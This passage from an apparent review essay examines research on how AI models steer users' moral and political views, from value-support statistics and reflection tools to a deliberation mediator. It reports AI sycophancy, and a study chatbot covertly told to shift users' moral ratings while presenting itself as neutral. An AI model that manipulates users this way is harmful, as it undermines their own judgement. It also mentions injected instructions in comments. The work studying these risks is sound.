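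*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) examines how often Claude supports or resists users' values in ordinary use. It covers about 308,000 conversations from February 2025 that weren't purely factual. A model classified Claude's responses to the values that users expressed. By that classification, Claude strongly supported users' values in 28.2 per cent of conversations, reframed them in 6.6 per cent and strongly resisted them in 3.0 per cent. Reframing, which means acknowledging a value while adding another perspective, was most common when people asked for psychological or interpersonal advice. In the remaining conversations, Claude responded more mildly or gave no clear response to the user's values.

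Strong support was more than four times as common as reframing and about nine times as common as strong resistance. These figures don't measure sycophancy. Any decent adviser would support a father who says he wants to be more patient with his children. The support would be sycophantic only if the assistant gave it because he had expressed that view, and would encourage a father who praised strictness just as much. The study didn't make that comparison, and it can't show whether anyone's values changed.

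### Which pull should be stronger

A model can take a user's side only if the user reveals it. In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, about four in five people began the first task by asking for an explanation of the topic, which reveals almost nothing about their opinion, so the model has to reply from its defaults. By contrast, a person describing a quarrel usually makes clear whose side they are on, and the model has no other account of it. I expect the model's leaning to matter most on unfamiliar questions, and sycophancy to matter most in personal conflicts.

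Both pulls appear in the conversations with voters in *Hidden Persuaders*. The replies favoured Biden even when the voter supported Trump, and more strongly when the voter already supported Biden. Afterwards, 42 Biden supporters said that the model had mostly agreed with them, compared with 6 Trump supporters. The two pulls go in the same direction when a user shares the model's leaning and partly cancel out when the user doesn't, which may be one reason why average effects are small.

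How firmly training has fixed the default should also matter. A model trained to reject racism will probably keep doing so when a user disagrees, but it may change how it ranks career against family after a single remark.

Suppose the man with the elderly mother writes that his sister calls him selfish for considering a care home, but that he is exhausted. The model may well take his side and tell him that he deserves a life of his own. If he asks only what a good son would do, the model has to weigh his duty against his freedom without any sign of which he favors. The two pulls could also work in sequence, since he might adopt the weighing in the first reply, repeat it as his own opinion and then find that the model agrees with him. No experiment described here tests this, but it would make a weak leaning in the model's first reply more important in a long conversation than it looks.

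Researchers could distinguish a model's own leaning from sycophancy by measuring the spread of opinion as well as the average. If two groups of equal size rate a policy at 40 and 60 out of 100, a leaning that adds 5 points to everyone's rating moves the groups to 45 and 65 and raises the average from 50 to 55. Sycophancy that pushes each group 5 points further in its own direction moves them to 35 and 65 and leaves the average at 50. An experiment that reports only average movement toward the model's position, as the main test by Aldahoul and colleagues does, would show no effect in the second case, even though everyone's opinion had moved.

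### Moral verdicts in 1.5 million conversations

The largest study of real use is *Who's in Charge?* by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026). They studied 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 to find out how often such conversations might lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't authentically theirs, or act against their values.

They define value judgement distortion potential as what arises when a user delegates moral judgements, and their understanding of their own values, to the AI. This gives the AI's values an opportunity to override the person's. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each relevant conversation on four levels:

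- none, if the AI helps the user clarify their own values and offers several perspectives
- mild, if the user occasionally asks for its opinion on values but keeps the final say
- moderate, if the user regularly relies on it for value judgements, for example by asking whether they are a good person
- severe, if the user systematically hands moral judgement over, for example by saying that they trust only its ethical guidance

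Anthropic estimates that roughly 1 conversation in 2,100 reached the severe level, about 1 in 210 the moderate level and about 1 in 70 the mild level, which together make up around 2 per cent of conversations. An assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 at the severe level.

About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development. Users typically asked whether they had been wrong or whether a partner's behaviour was acceptable. Claude judged people's characters, using labels such as "toxic" or "narcissistic", and told users what to do about them. Users rarely pushed back. Anthropic emphasises that users asked for these judgements, which is different from Claude pressing its values on them unasked.

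The ratings measure only "potential", which Sharma and colleagues compare to the position of a doctor, who has a great deal of power over a patient's decisions but may use it entirely in the patient's interest. The researchers couldn't observe what users really valued. A conversation in which Claude tells a woman that her partner's behaviour is abusive could receive a high rating because she kept asking Claude to judge, even if she needed to hear it.

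The study of 1.5 million conversations found no case in which value judgement distortion had demonstrably happened. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because the method depends on people showing the distortion in the same conversation, for instance by expressing regret. Someone who has adopted a judgement that isn't their own without noticing would have nothing to report.

The ratings are also uncertain. Over 95 per cent of them fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "mild" and "moderate" as a match. Rare categories are especially sensitive to mistakes. If the classifier wrongly labelled 1 ordinary conversation in 5,000 as severe, those errors would make up about two fifths of the cases labelled severe.

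The scale's larger limitation for studying steering is that it records who makes a judgement but not which way that judgement leans. When Claude calls someone's partner manipulative after hearing one side of the story, it may be applying its own standards or repeating the user's. The study therefore doesn't show whether people moved toward Claude's values or became more committed to their own.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion got a larger share of thumbs up than average. This suggests that people like receiving a verdict, at least at the time, as they liked the sycophantic model in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues. But people who leave feedback aren't typical users, they rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have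 rated a reply that left the question for them to answer.

Ratings were below average when the text contained signs that a person had actually judged or acted against their own values. Regret is one of those signs, so this is partly true by definition. But people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings.

Training a model directly on such feedback might reward it for giving verdicts. Sharma and colleagues examined a preference model, the kind of program that scores replies during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the replies it scored highest made little difference to how common such answers were, so this part of the training did little to encourage or discourage them.

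Two of the paper's four authors, including the lead author, worked at Anthropic, and the team used Anthropic's models to judge Claude, Anthropic's own assistant. The conversations are private, so outsiders can't check the ratings. The researchers did publish their prompts and rating scales, which other companies could apply to their own assistants. They also reported results that were not especially favorable to Claude.

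## Tools for private moral reflection

People who asked Claude whether they had been wrong in a quarrel wanted a verdict, and often got one. Philosophers and computer scientists have designed other tools to help people reach their own verdicts by examining what they value and what follows from it. Some of these tools never state a moral opinion, but they may still steer users.

### What the tools are for

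One of the earlier designs applies principles that the user already has. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) starts with someone who wants to recycle an empty cup but doesn't know what it is made of or where the rubbish from each bin goes, and doesn't have time to find out. The advisor would ask users what they care about, gather the facts and tell them which option fits best. For a user who cares about animal welfare, it might find a restaurant that serves no meat from intensive farms.

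The idea comes from the philosopher Roderick Firth, who imagined an "ideal observer" who knows every non-moral fact, has no personal stake or emotional bias, and judges consistently. Firth's observer would give everyone the same verdict, whereas the advisor's verdicts depend on the user because they all have the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this".

The designers still influence the result. A panel of experts would build in "moral filters", such as a rule against advising anyone to steal. Users without a moral theory of their own would choose from criteria that the advisor offers. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that the advisor might ideally even become a "persuader", helping people toward more objective moral codes.

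In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) object that this design leaves the user too little to do. Once she has chosen her values, she only has to accept or reject each recommendation, without understanding how it follows from them. If the machine stopped working, she might decide no better than she did before using it. She would also have little reason to question her values.

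In their alternative, the user proposes a solution, and the assistant looks for weaknesses in it, as Socrates did with the people he questioned. The assistant starts without a list of values, and the user has "the first and the final word". Lara (2021) defends this approach in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, arguing that AI should increase people's capacity to decide for themselves rather than influence their behaviour directly.

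Lara and Deckers propose a Socratic assistant that would ask the user questions and also point out factual mistakes, ambiguous words and errors of logic. It would warn her when she may be too tired or hungry to think well, and tell her when her view is far from common sense.

Some of these jobs involve taking a moral position. Suppose someone defends one action because it makes people happy and another because it respects a person, whatever the effect on happiness. Lara and Deckers want the assistant to ask for a further principle that reconciles the two. A utilitarian would welcome that request, but a follower of the 20th-century British philosopher W. D. Ross would see nothing to reconcile, because Ross thought that people have several basic duties and no master principle for ranking them.

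Other tools interview people so that an AI system can learn their values. In moral graph elicitation, which Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed in 2024, a chatbot asks people what matters to them in a situation and writes up the values behind their answers. Participants then judge which values are wiser for that situation, and these judgements link the values into a graph. Each interview is private, though the graph combines the answers of many people.

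Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, tested a related tool with 30 people. Twenty-one of them taught a software agent what they meant by "respectful" behaviour. They watched the agent pick apples on a grid divided into four orchards with different owners, and explained whether it had behaved respectfully. GPT-4 Turbo then suggested what their judgements might depend on, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, and other things to consider, such as whether it stole apples or helped pick up rubbish. People's definitions varied widely, and the tool captured them more accurately than the comparison systems did.

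Suggestions like these can help people reflect. But if a woman had never thought of rubbish and now includes it in her definition of respect, the tool has helped change that definition. If the tool then predicts her judgements accurately, it does so using a definition that includes its own suggestion.

### An opponent on request

CONSIDER, a prototype from the University of Oxford, gives the user someone to disagree with. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*. They designed it for subjects such as abortion and immigration, on which people's opinions are often part of their identity and there may be no middle ground to find. A session has five stages:

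1. The user picks a topic and narrows it to a specific question.
2. An AI agent asks what she believes, why, and how strongly, then writes a summary for her to confirm or correct.
3. Another agent uses the summary to write a profile of someone who disagrees with her, including the commitments that person would never give up.
4. A third agent argues from this profile. It also asks questions and tries to establish whether the disagreement is about facts or values.
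5. Further models analyse the conversation and show her where the two sides agreed, which moral themes came up and how much humility she displayed.

The fixed profile in the third stage is a precaution against sycophancy. Without it, the opponent might start agreeing with the user or just negate what she wrote.

The researchers base their aim on John Stuart Mill's argument that opposing views are worth hearing. Such a view may be true or partly true, and answering even an entirely false one helps people understand their own position. So CONSIDER doesn't count it as a success when people become more moderate. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues note that someone who moves from 7 to 4 on a scale about immigration may have reconsidered the question, or may just be tired or deferring to the machine. The same doubt applies to most of the experiments on steering.

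Nobody has yet tested what CONSIDER does to its users' opinions. Sixteen experts tried it in February 2026, and their discussion produced a list of seven risks:

- displacement, if people come to prefer arguing with the tool to arguing with each other
- belief offloading, if the tool becomes part of how people form and maintain their moral beliefs
- homogeneity of values, if the opposing views seem diverse but come from a narrow range
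- techno-solutionism, the habit of treating social and political problems as technical ones
- entrenchment, if hearing the other side hardens people's convictions
- playing to win, if people treat the conversation as a contest
- psychological harm, especially to people who are already vulnerable

Belief offloading and homogeneity of values are the most relevant to steering. Both can occur even when the tool works as its designers intended.

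### Telling people and showing them

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, compare two ways to let a friend know it is raining. You can tell her, and she takes your word for it, or you can point at the window so she sees it herself. They call a moral advisor an authority machine if people are meant to take its advice on trust, and an inspiration machine if it gives them something to think through.

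Landes and colleagues give several reasons for preferring inspiration. Someone who knows only that an act is wrong will struggle with an unfamiliar case, while someone who understands why it is wrong can often work the new case out, and nobody else can do this understanding for her. People may also owe it to their community to use their own judgement, because if everyone defers, nobody will notice when the authority is mistaken. Moral skills also need practice, so people who always defer may lose them. Landes and colleagues therefore favour the Socratic assistant over the advisor that Giubilini and Savulescu propose.

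But they don't think asking questions is enough. "Are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" is a question, but it implies a moral claim. A blunt statement can also inspire reflection if the user treats it as a claim to examine. Whether a response inspires reflection therefore depends largely on the user's attitude, which designers can encourage but can't control. In the trolley experiments, people followed ChatGPT's advice about as readily when it gave no reasons as when it did, so some users will probably treat even an inspiration machine as an authority.

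The rain example also makes showing look safer than it is. Anyone who looks out of the window will learn what she needs to know about the weather, but a decision about an elderly father depends on more than one consideration. A tool can steer a woman by drawing her attention only to her father's loneliness, even if she sees for herself, correctly, that he is lonely.

*Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors* (Leuenberger, 2025) raises a different problem with advisors that adapt to one user. According to Hohnen-Ford and colleagues' summary, Leuenberger argues that these advisors extrapolate conservatively from a person's existing commitments, and so may leave her less room to develop. Leuenberger thinks she would be better off with a general advisor that exposes her to competing views. Suppose a woman tells her advisor at 25 that her career comes first. If it still puts her career first when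 she is 40 and her father falls ill, its advice may keep her from noticing that she has changed, and she may not think to update the setting.

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls a related difficulty the Anchoring Problem: a personalised advisor needs some version of the user to follow, but her current self may not be who she wants to become. Lang proposes "co-reasoning", in which the user takes part in the deliberation and the advisor confronts her with discrepancies between her stated values, her aspirations and her behaviour. This should help protect her values from being hijacked. But the advisor can't tell from a discrepancy alone which side is wrong. If a woman says that family comes first and works 60 hours a week, the advisor could ask why she works so much or whether family really does come first. The first question pushes her to change her behaviour,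 and the second to revise her stated values.

A personalised advisor can therefore entrench a user's current view, much as sycophancy does. A general advisor can lead the user to question that view, but the model then chooses which competing views the user hears, so its own leanings have more influence.

### Where a leaning can enter

Even if a tool never states an opinion, its first question suggests what kind of problem the user has. If she is making a decision about her father's care, "What do you owe your father?" frames it as a matter of duty, while "What do you want your life to look like in ten years?" frames it as a matter of planning. The model then generates its next question partly from her answer, so the conversation may continue along the same lines without anyone intending it.

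The tool also can't name every consideration, so it must select some. A user can reject the ones she sees, but they don't show her what is missing. In Blair and colleagues' example, the tool adds two considerations to the one it has identified. CONSIDER's opponent has only one profile at a time, so someone who supports abortion rights might hear a secular argument about when a person's life begins but never a religious one, or the reverse. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues acknowledge that the political and moral biases of language models could narrow the range of opponents.

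A summary can change the meaning of what a person said while seeming only to repeat it. Suppose a user says of her father, "I'd feel terrible leaving him on his own." The tool could write "You feel guilty about leaving" or "Looking after your father matters to you." Both are fair, but people try to get over guilt, whereas they try to live up to what matters to them.

Hohnen-Ford and colleagues think the risk of belief offloading in CONSIDER is greatest at this stage, because people who use it repeatedly may adopt its vocabulary instead of their own. They describe asking users to confirm the summary as a partial check, but it may be a weak one, since the British writers rarely edited the paragraphs AI had written for them. A misleading summary also affects the later stages, because the opponent's profile depends on it.

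The options a tool offers also matter. If it asks whether she will take a distant job or stay with her father, she may not think of asking the employer to wait six months, or her brother to share the care. Giubilini and Savulescu hope that offering people ethical criteria to choose from will help them develop morally. It could, but people are more likely to adopt a listed criterion than one they have to think of themselves.

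Finally, a tool can influence people's conclusions by when it stops challenging them. Suppose each challenge has a one in five chance of changing a person's mind. If the tool challenges people who decide to stay once, and people who decide to leave up to three times, 20 per cent of the first group will change their minds and 49 per cent of the second. The assistant that Lara and Deckers propose could produce such a difference, because it asks people to think more carefully when they depart from common sense. This extra scrutiny favours common views, although Lara and Deckers say the assistant shouldn't be biased toward them.

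Feedback after the conversation can have a similar effect. CONSIDER assesses a user's "epistemic humility", including how much they acknowledged uncertainty. This seems reasonable for many questions about immigration, but someone who is certain that torture is always wrong might get a poor assessment for a conviction many people would admire.

A designer could use any of these points to deliberately push people toward a conclusion, but a model's default habits could have the same effect. If a model tends to describe family duties in terms of guilt and careers in terms of growth, it will probably do so for thousands of users.

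### One decision, two conversations

In an invented case, a woman is offered a job she has wanted for years, in a city five hours away. Her father lives near her, has started having falls, and depends on her for shopping and company. The table shows two ways a reflection tool might discuss the decision with her.

| Part of the conversation | Conversation A | Conversation B |
|---|---|---|
| Opening question | What does your father rely on you for at the moment? | What would this job let you do that you can't do now? |
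| Considerations | How would he cope after a fall? Is there anything you have promised him or your family? | Could the higher salary pay for a carer? How might you feel toward him if you turned it down? |
| Summary | You want to be there for him while he needs you. | You feel guilty about leaving, but you have worked toward this for years. |
| Options | Stay in your present job, or look for a better one nearby. | Accept and visit every fortnight, or accept and help him move closer. |
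| Closing question | Does that feel right to you? | Does that feel right to you? |

Neither conversation contains a recommendation, and a good friend might ask any of these questions. Yet the woman could easily decide to stay after the first conversation and to go after the second.

This can happen without any change in her values. Suppose her reasons for staying are her father's safety, his loneliness and a promise to her late mother, and she would give them weights of 4, 3 and 3 if she considered everything. Her reasons for going are the work, the money and the fear that she would come to resent him, with the same weights. Each side totals 10, so she is undecided. If all the reasons for staying come up in conversation A, and the only reason for going that she thinks of herself is the work, staying wins by 10 to 4. If all the reasons for going come up in conversation B, and the only reason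 for staying that she thinks of herself is her father's safety, going wins by the same margin.

People don't really decide by adding up numbers, and someone who has worried about her father for months will probably remember most of the reasons without help. The effect should be larger for someone who has just started thinking about the problem. A tool could go through both sets of questions, but it would still have to start with one and write a summary at the end.

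No single question in either conversation would look suspicious to the woman or to someone checking the tool. To tell whether the tool is guiding her or supporting her, they would at least have to compare whole conversations.

### A coach with instructions to change people's minds

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a chatbot uses such questions on purpose. The final sample was 53 people with an average age of 23, recruited through advertisements and emails at the University of Hong Kong. They rated, from 1 to 9, how immoral the behaviour was in eight scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly or a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler.

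After each rating, participants spent five minutes speaking aloud to a chatbot and reading its replies. Four of the conversations were about the scenario they had just rated, and the other four were about a neutral subject, such as whether cats or dogs are better. Participants then rated the scenario again, and 47 of them did so once more about two weeks later.

The hidden instructions for the moral conversations described the chatbot as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position". They also told the chatbot to push the person's rating down if it started above 5, up if it started below 5, and in a random direction if it started at exactly 5.

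To make people stricter, the coach was instructed to emphasise considerations such as foreseeable harm, irreversible consequences and the duties of someone's role. To make them more lenient, it was to emphasise the pressure the wrongdoer was under, what they didn't know and whether the damage could be repaired. It was to use questions and comparisons, without judging the user or revealing which way it was guiding them. This is much like conversations A and B, except that the coach was told which way to guide the user.

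The average ratings for the 26 people who had both kinds of moral conversation, and completed the follow-up, were as follows.

| Conversation | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coach aimed for a stricter rating | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Coach aimed for a more lenient rating | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Neutral subject | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The coach shifted people's ratings in both intended directions, and the ratings had not returned to their earlier levels two weeks later. Whether the effects lasted was not measured in the writing experiments, so even a two-week follow-up is useful. People's views on how severely to punish the wrongdoers changed less consistently.

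Participants found the coach and the neutral chatbot about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer that participants were unaware of the influence, but a person can like a chatbot and still suspect that it was designed to influence them. Asking participants whether the coach had tried to change their minds would have been a better test.

The reference to moral values in the paper's title is an overstatement. The researchers chose scenarios that people in a pilot study had rated near the middle of the scale, so that ratings could move in either direction. Someone who becomes a little more lenient about nepotism may still value fairness as much as before.

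### How much of the change came from the coach

Because each person's first rating determined the coach's direction, some of the change could be regression to the mean. People's ratings vary a little from one occasion to the next, so an unusually high or low rating tends to be followed by one closer to the person's average. A man who would normally give the teacher with the ruler a 6 might give her an 8 in the 13 seconds he has to answer. If he says 6 the next time, the coach will seem to have persuaded him.

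Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by splitting the scenarios from the neutral conversations into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below 5. Right after the conversations, these ratings hadn't changed significantly, but ratings of the scenarios people had discussed with the coach had. Regression to the mean therefore doesn't explain the immediate effect very well.

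The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. Between the session and the follow-up, high ratings in the neutral condition also fell, which the researchers attribute to regression to the mean, while ratings that the coach had already lowered stayed roughly the same. Some of the drop that remained after two weeks would therefore probably have happened without the coach. Estimating how much would require comparing the full change from first rating to last in high-rated scenarios with and without the coach, but the researchers' check covers only the change after the session.

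The paper's overall measure of persuasion has a related flaw. It can score the same changes higher after moral conversations with the coach than after neutral ones. The measure divides each change by the first rating. For moral conversations, changes in the coach's direction count as positive, but for neutral ones, only increases count as positive. Suppose a person changes one rating from 8 to 7 and another from 3 to 4. If both changes were in the coach's direction, they would score 0.125 and 0.333 after moral conversations, an average of 0.23. After neutral conversations, they would score −0.125 and 0.333, an average of 0.10.

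The neutral conversations also can't separate the effect of the coach's steering from the effect of thinking about the scenario for five minutes. Someone who gives a quick, extreme rating might moderate it after discussing the case with anybody. An unsteered coach would be a better comparison. Choosing the steering direction at random for each scenario would be better still, because the coach would then sometimes have to push high ratings higher, and regression to the mean can't explain a change in that direction.

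The paper's effect sizes also appear to be wrong. For the overall difference straight after the conversations, it reports d = 0.181 and t(50) = 3.514, where t is a statistic that grows with both the effect and the number of people. When the same people take part in both conditions, d is usually t divided by the square root of the number of people, which here gives 3.514 / √51, or about 0.49.

The paper probably reports the standard deviation of the changes as d, when it should have divided the average change by that standard deviation. The same correction makes sense of the other figures. At two weeks, the overall difference averaged 0.128 and the reported d was 0.413. Dividing 0.128 by 0.413 gives 0.31, which matches the d implied by the reported t. The next table applies the correction to the changes in ratings.

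| Change from the first rating | Points | Reported d | Points divided by reported d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter, straight after | 1.25 | 1.576 | 0.79 |
| Stricter, two weeks later | 1.48 | 2.269 | 0.65 |
| More lenient, straight after | 0.39 | 0.735 | 0.54 |
| More lenient, two weeks later | 0.53 | 1.038 | 0.51 |

Effects of 0.5 to 0.8 are still medium to large by the usual convention, but they describe changes within the same people, so they aren't directly comparable with the d of about 0.2 for opinions in the 2023 writing experiment. The paper also claims that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, because the reported values of d increased. If those values are standard deviations, the increase means only that people's changes became more varied. The corrected effects are slightly smaller at two weeks, and the paper reports no significant difference between ratings straight after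 the conversations and at follow-up.

Even with these problems, the immediate results are reasonable evidence that a guided reflection conversation can steer people's moral judgements. They don't show that existing reflection tools do so, since the researchers used each person's first answer to decide which way the coach would steer them.

By contrast, a default model that tended to treat hitting a student as very wrong would presumably push people who began at 7 upward as well as those who began at 3. Researchers could test for this by removing the coach's instructions to change the rating, measuring how the model rates each scenario, and checking whether people move toward its rating from both above and below.

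## When one model serves many people

If a model's judgments of some behaviour are harsher than most people's, they may push all its users toward the harsher view. Human advisers have leanings too, but these vary between advisers, so their effects on a population partly cancel out.

Suppose 1,000 people rate from 0 to 100 how strongly they support legalising assisted dying, and each then asks an adviser about it. Each adviser moves the person's rating by 5 points, up or down depending on the adviser's leaning. If the advisers' leanings are independent and equally likely to go either way, about 500 people move up and 500 move down. The average shift has a standard deviation of 5/√1,000, or about 0.16 points. If all 1,000 people ask the same model instead, they move the same way, and the average shift is 5 points.

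A shift of that size can create a majority. If the ratings follow a bell curve centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 25, a shared upward shift of 5 points raises the proportion of people above 50 from 50 to 58 per cent. Independent shifts leave that proportion at about 50 per cent.

Real advisers aren't fully independent, since doctors from the same medical school or priests in the same church tend to share opinions. If r is the correlation between any two advisers' effects and n is the number of people, the standard deviation of the average shift is

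5 × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

With r = 0.1, this is 1.6 points, ten times as much as with independent advisers. Adding more people hardly reduces it. Using several models would help only if they leaned in different directions, but most of the widely used ones up to 2025 leaned left by American standards.

When people get advice from many different sources, the advisers' opposing biases cancel out only on average. A woman whose uncle talks her into a bad decision isn't helped when someone else's uncle makes the opposite mistake. A bias shared by all of a model's users is also easier to find and correct, because researchers can test one model but not thousands of separate advisers.

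### How the Habermas Machine drafts a group statement

When a model writes on behalf of a group, its leaning could affect a conclusion that everyone in the group then shares. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a system from Google DeepMind that does this. They call it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. In total, 5,734 adults in the UK took part in the research. They usually worked in groups of five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A discussion of one question took about 15 minutes:

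1. Each member privately writes an opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. A language model drafts 16 candidate statements for the group from these opinions.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank the candidates. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes of equal weight and picks a winner.
4. The system repeats this to produce several statements, which the members rank themselves.
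5. Each member privately criticises the top-ranked statement, and the system uses the critiques to write revised statements.
6. Members rank the revised statements, then choose between the best original and the best revision.

In one experiment with 439 people, the researchers randomly chose one member of each group to act as mediator, trained them, and paid them a bonus each time the group preferred their statement. Members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The mediators weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine outperforms experienced mediators. The machine's statements were longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, but saw no clear difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the opinions.

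The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, and it rose by about 8 points on average. In a group of five, a move from 3–2 to 4–1 raises the difference from 20 to 60, so an 8-point increase equals one person switching to the majority in one discussion out of five. Agreement didn't change in groups that only read and rated each other's opinions. But in an exploratory analysis, groups also converged when the human mediator's statement won, so the mediation may matter more than whether an AI does it.

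### Whether it favoured a side

To test whether the statements neglected minorities, the researchers converted texts into embeddings and measured how close each was to "agree" or "disagree". The minority made up 29 per cent of a group on average, and its opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. People's opinions still moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority, but groups that saw more statements on the majority's side didn't move further that way.

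A second test used an online citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five of those questions, opinion tended to shift in the same direction across groups.

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
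| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

Four of these positions are more popular on the British left, and national pride is more popular on the right, so a simple left-wing leaning wouldn't explain all five shifts. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups with more of their statements on the "agree" side of the group's median opinion moved further toward agreeing with a position. They found no significant relationship and concluded that bias in the model didn't cause the shifts.

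That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. The estimated slope was 0.11, with a standard error of 0.07. If that estimate is right, a group whose statements all favoured agreement would have had 11 percentage points more of its members move towards agreement than a group with no such statements, but the true figure could plausibly be anything from −3 to 25. The test also measures the position a statement takes but not the reasons it includes. A statement on prisons could match the group's median position and still discuss overcrowding at length without mentioning victims. All the groups in the assembly used the machine, so a parallel assembly with human mediators or a different model would help show whether the shifts depended on it.

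### What counts as common ground

Some critics object to the goal of the system rather than its accuracy. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes several of their arguments. Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never said deliberation should be structured to end in consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that the optimisation target, the training data and the method of combining votes all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for. Oleart and Palomo Hernández also criticise the use of technology to solve political problems, because it can take the politics out of them.

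Suppose three members of a group want to admit more asylum seekers and two want to admit fewer, but all five dislike the long delays. All five could endorse a statement calling for "a fair and efficient system" that doesn't address how many people to admit. Members can object to the omission in their critiques, but a system that looks for the most widely acceptable statement can still favor one that avoids the subject. Members also rank only the statements the model drafts, so the model determines which compromises they can choose.

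Tessler and colleagues reply that a statement need not express a single view, and that people may endorse it because it describes their disagreement fairly. In a later paper, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), they suggest that "common ground" could include a statement that the group agrees on one thing but disagrees on another, which could serve as an agenda for further discussion. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues note that the Habermas Machine, unlike some chatbots meant to reduce polarisation, doesn't treat the middle of an opinion scale as the goal.

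These replies show that the method can accommodate disagreement, but not how often it does when training rewards endorsement. The outside raters found the statements informative, which is some evidence that they aren't vague. A more direct test would count how many of the disagreements in a group's original opinions appear in the winning statement.

The machine also doesn't attempt some tasks, such as checking facts. Its designers say it should be part of a larger process with carefully chosen participants. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the experimental findings but argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. Group members in the experiments exchanged text through the system and never had to talk to each other.

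### Summarising thousands of opinions

On Polis, an online platform that Taiwan, Singapore and Finland have used nationally, participants write short comments and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. Software then groups people who vote alike and finds the comments that are popular in every group, as well as those that best distinguish the groups. In 2018, about 2,000 of the 65,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, took part in a Polis conversation about improving the area. *Habermolt* (2026) describes Polis as mapping disagreement, whereas the Habermas Machine condenses opinions into one statement.

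Polis didn't originally use language models, so any common ground it found was in participants' own words. But each conversation took people dozens of hours to analyse. Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, tested Anthropic's Claude for several of these tasks and ranked them roughly by risk. They considered sorting comments into topics the safest, followed by summarising results, and predicting how people would vote the riskiest. The risks they name include:

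- bias
- invented facts
- hidden instructions in participants' comments that take control of the model
- a lack of transparency

Even sorting comments can lose important context. If a model files a comment about police stopping young men under "crime" rather than "discrimination", readers of the report may misunderstand the comment. Small and colleagues recommend letting people correct the topics the model assigns, and having participants vote on the model's text just as they vote on comments. They also point out that human organisers, who write the first comments and remove unsuitable ones, already risk silencing people or biasing the results.

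*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests summaries on a larger scale. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions and had five models summarise them. Another 4,500 people wrote their own opinion and rated how well a summary represented it. The researchers then trained a small model on these ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 models.

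For two of the ten questions, on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions per question and asked each writer whether their opinion differed from most Americans'. Summaries represented people less well if they said yes. The gap was up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. For comparison, the best and worst models differed by at most about 0.1 in how well they represented opinions. When software instead picked out the opinions with the most unusual content, the gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. For randomly chosen opinions, they were 0.002 or less.

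Some of this gap is unavoidable, since a short summary of 1,000 opinions can reasonably leave out that one respondent used AI to help ferment kombucha. The judge could also contribute to the gap, since its scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with human ratings. If it gives low scores to opinions that people word unusually or hesitantly, there would be a gap even when the summary covers those opinions. The random comparison doesn't rule this out, because randomly chosen opinions are mostly worded in ordinary ways. Having people with minority opinions rate the summaries would be a better test.

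*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites the study as evidence that the order of the opinions also affects summaries. The study's introduction lists order bias among its findings, but its results section reports no meaningful effect of order.

A summary that neglects minority views favours the majority's opinion, which may differ from the model's own leaning. Researchers could test for that leaning by giving the model equal numbers of comments for and against tariffs and checking which side the summary represents better.

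One way to limit a model's influence is to select participants' own comments instead of summarising them. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compares rules for doing this fairly. Under one common rule, a selection of seven comments might count as fair because two are very popular, regardless of the other five. A stricter rule requires each comment to represent about the same number of people.

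### Western suggestions for Indian writers

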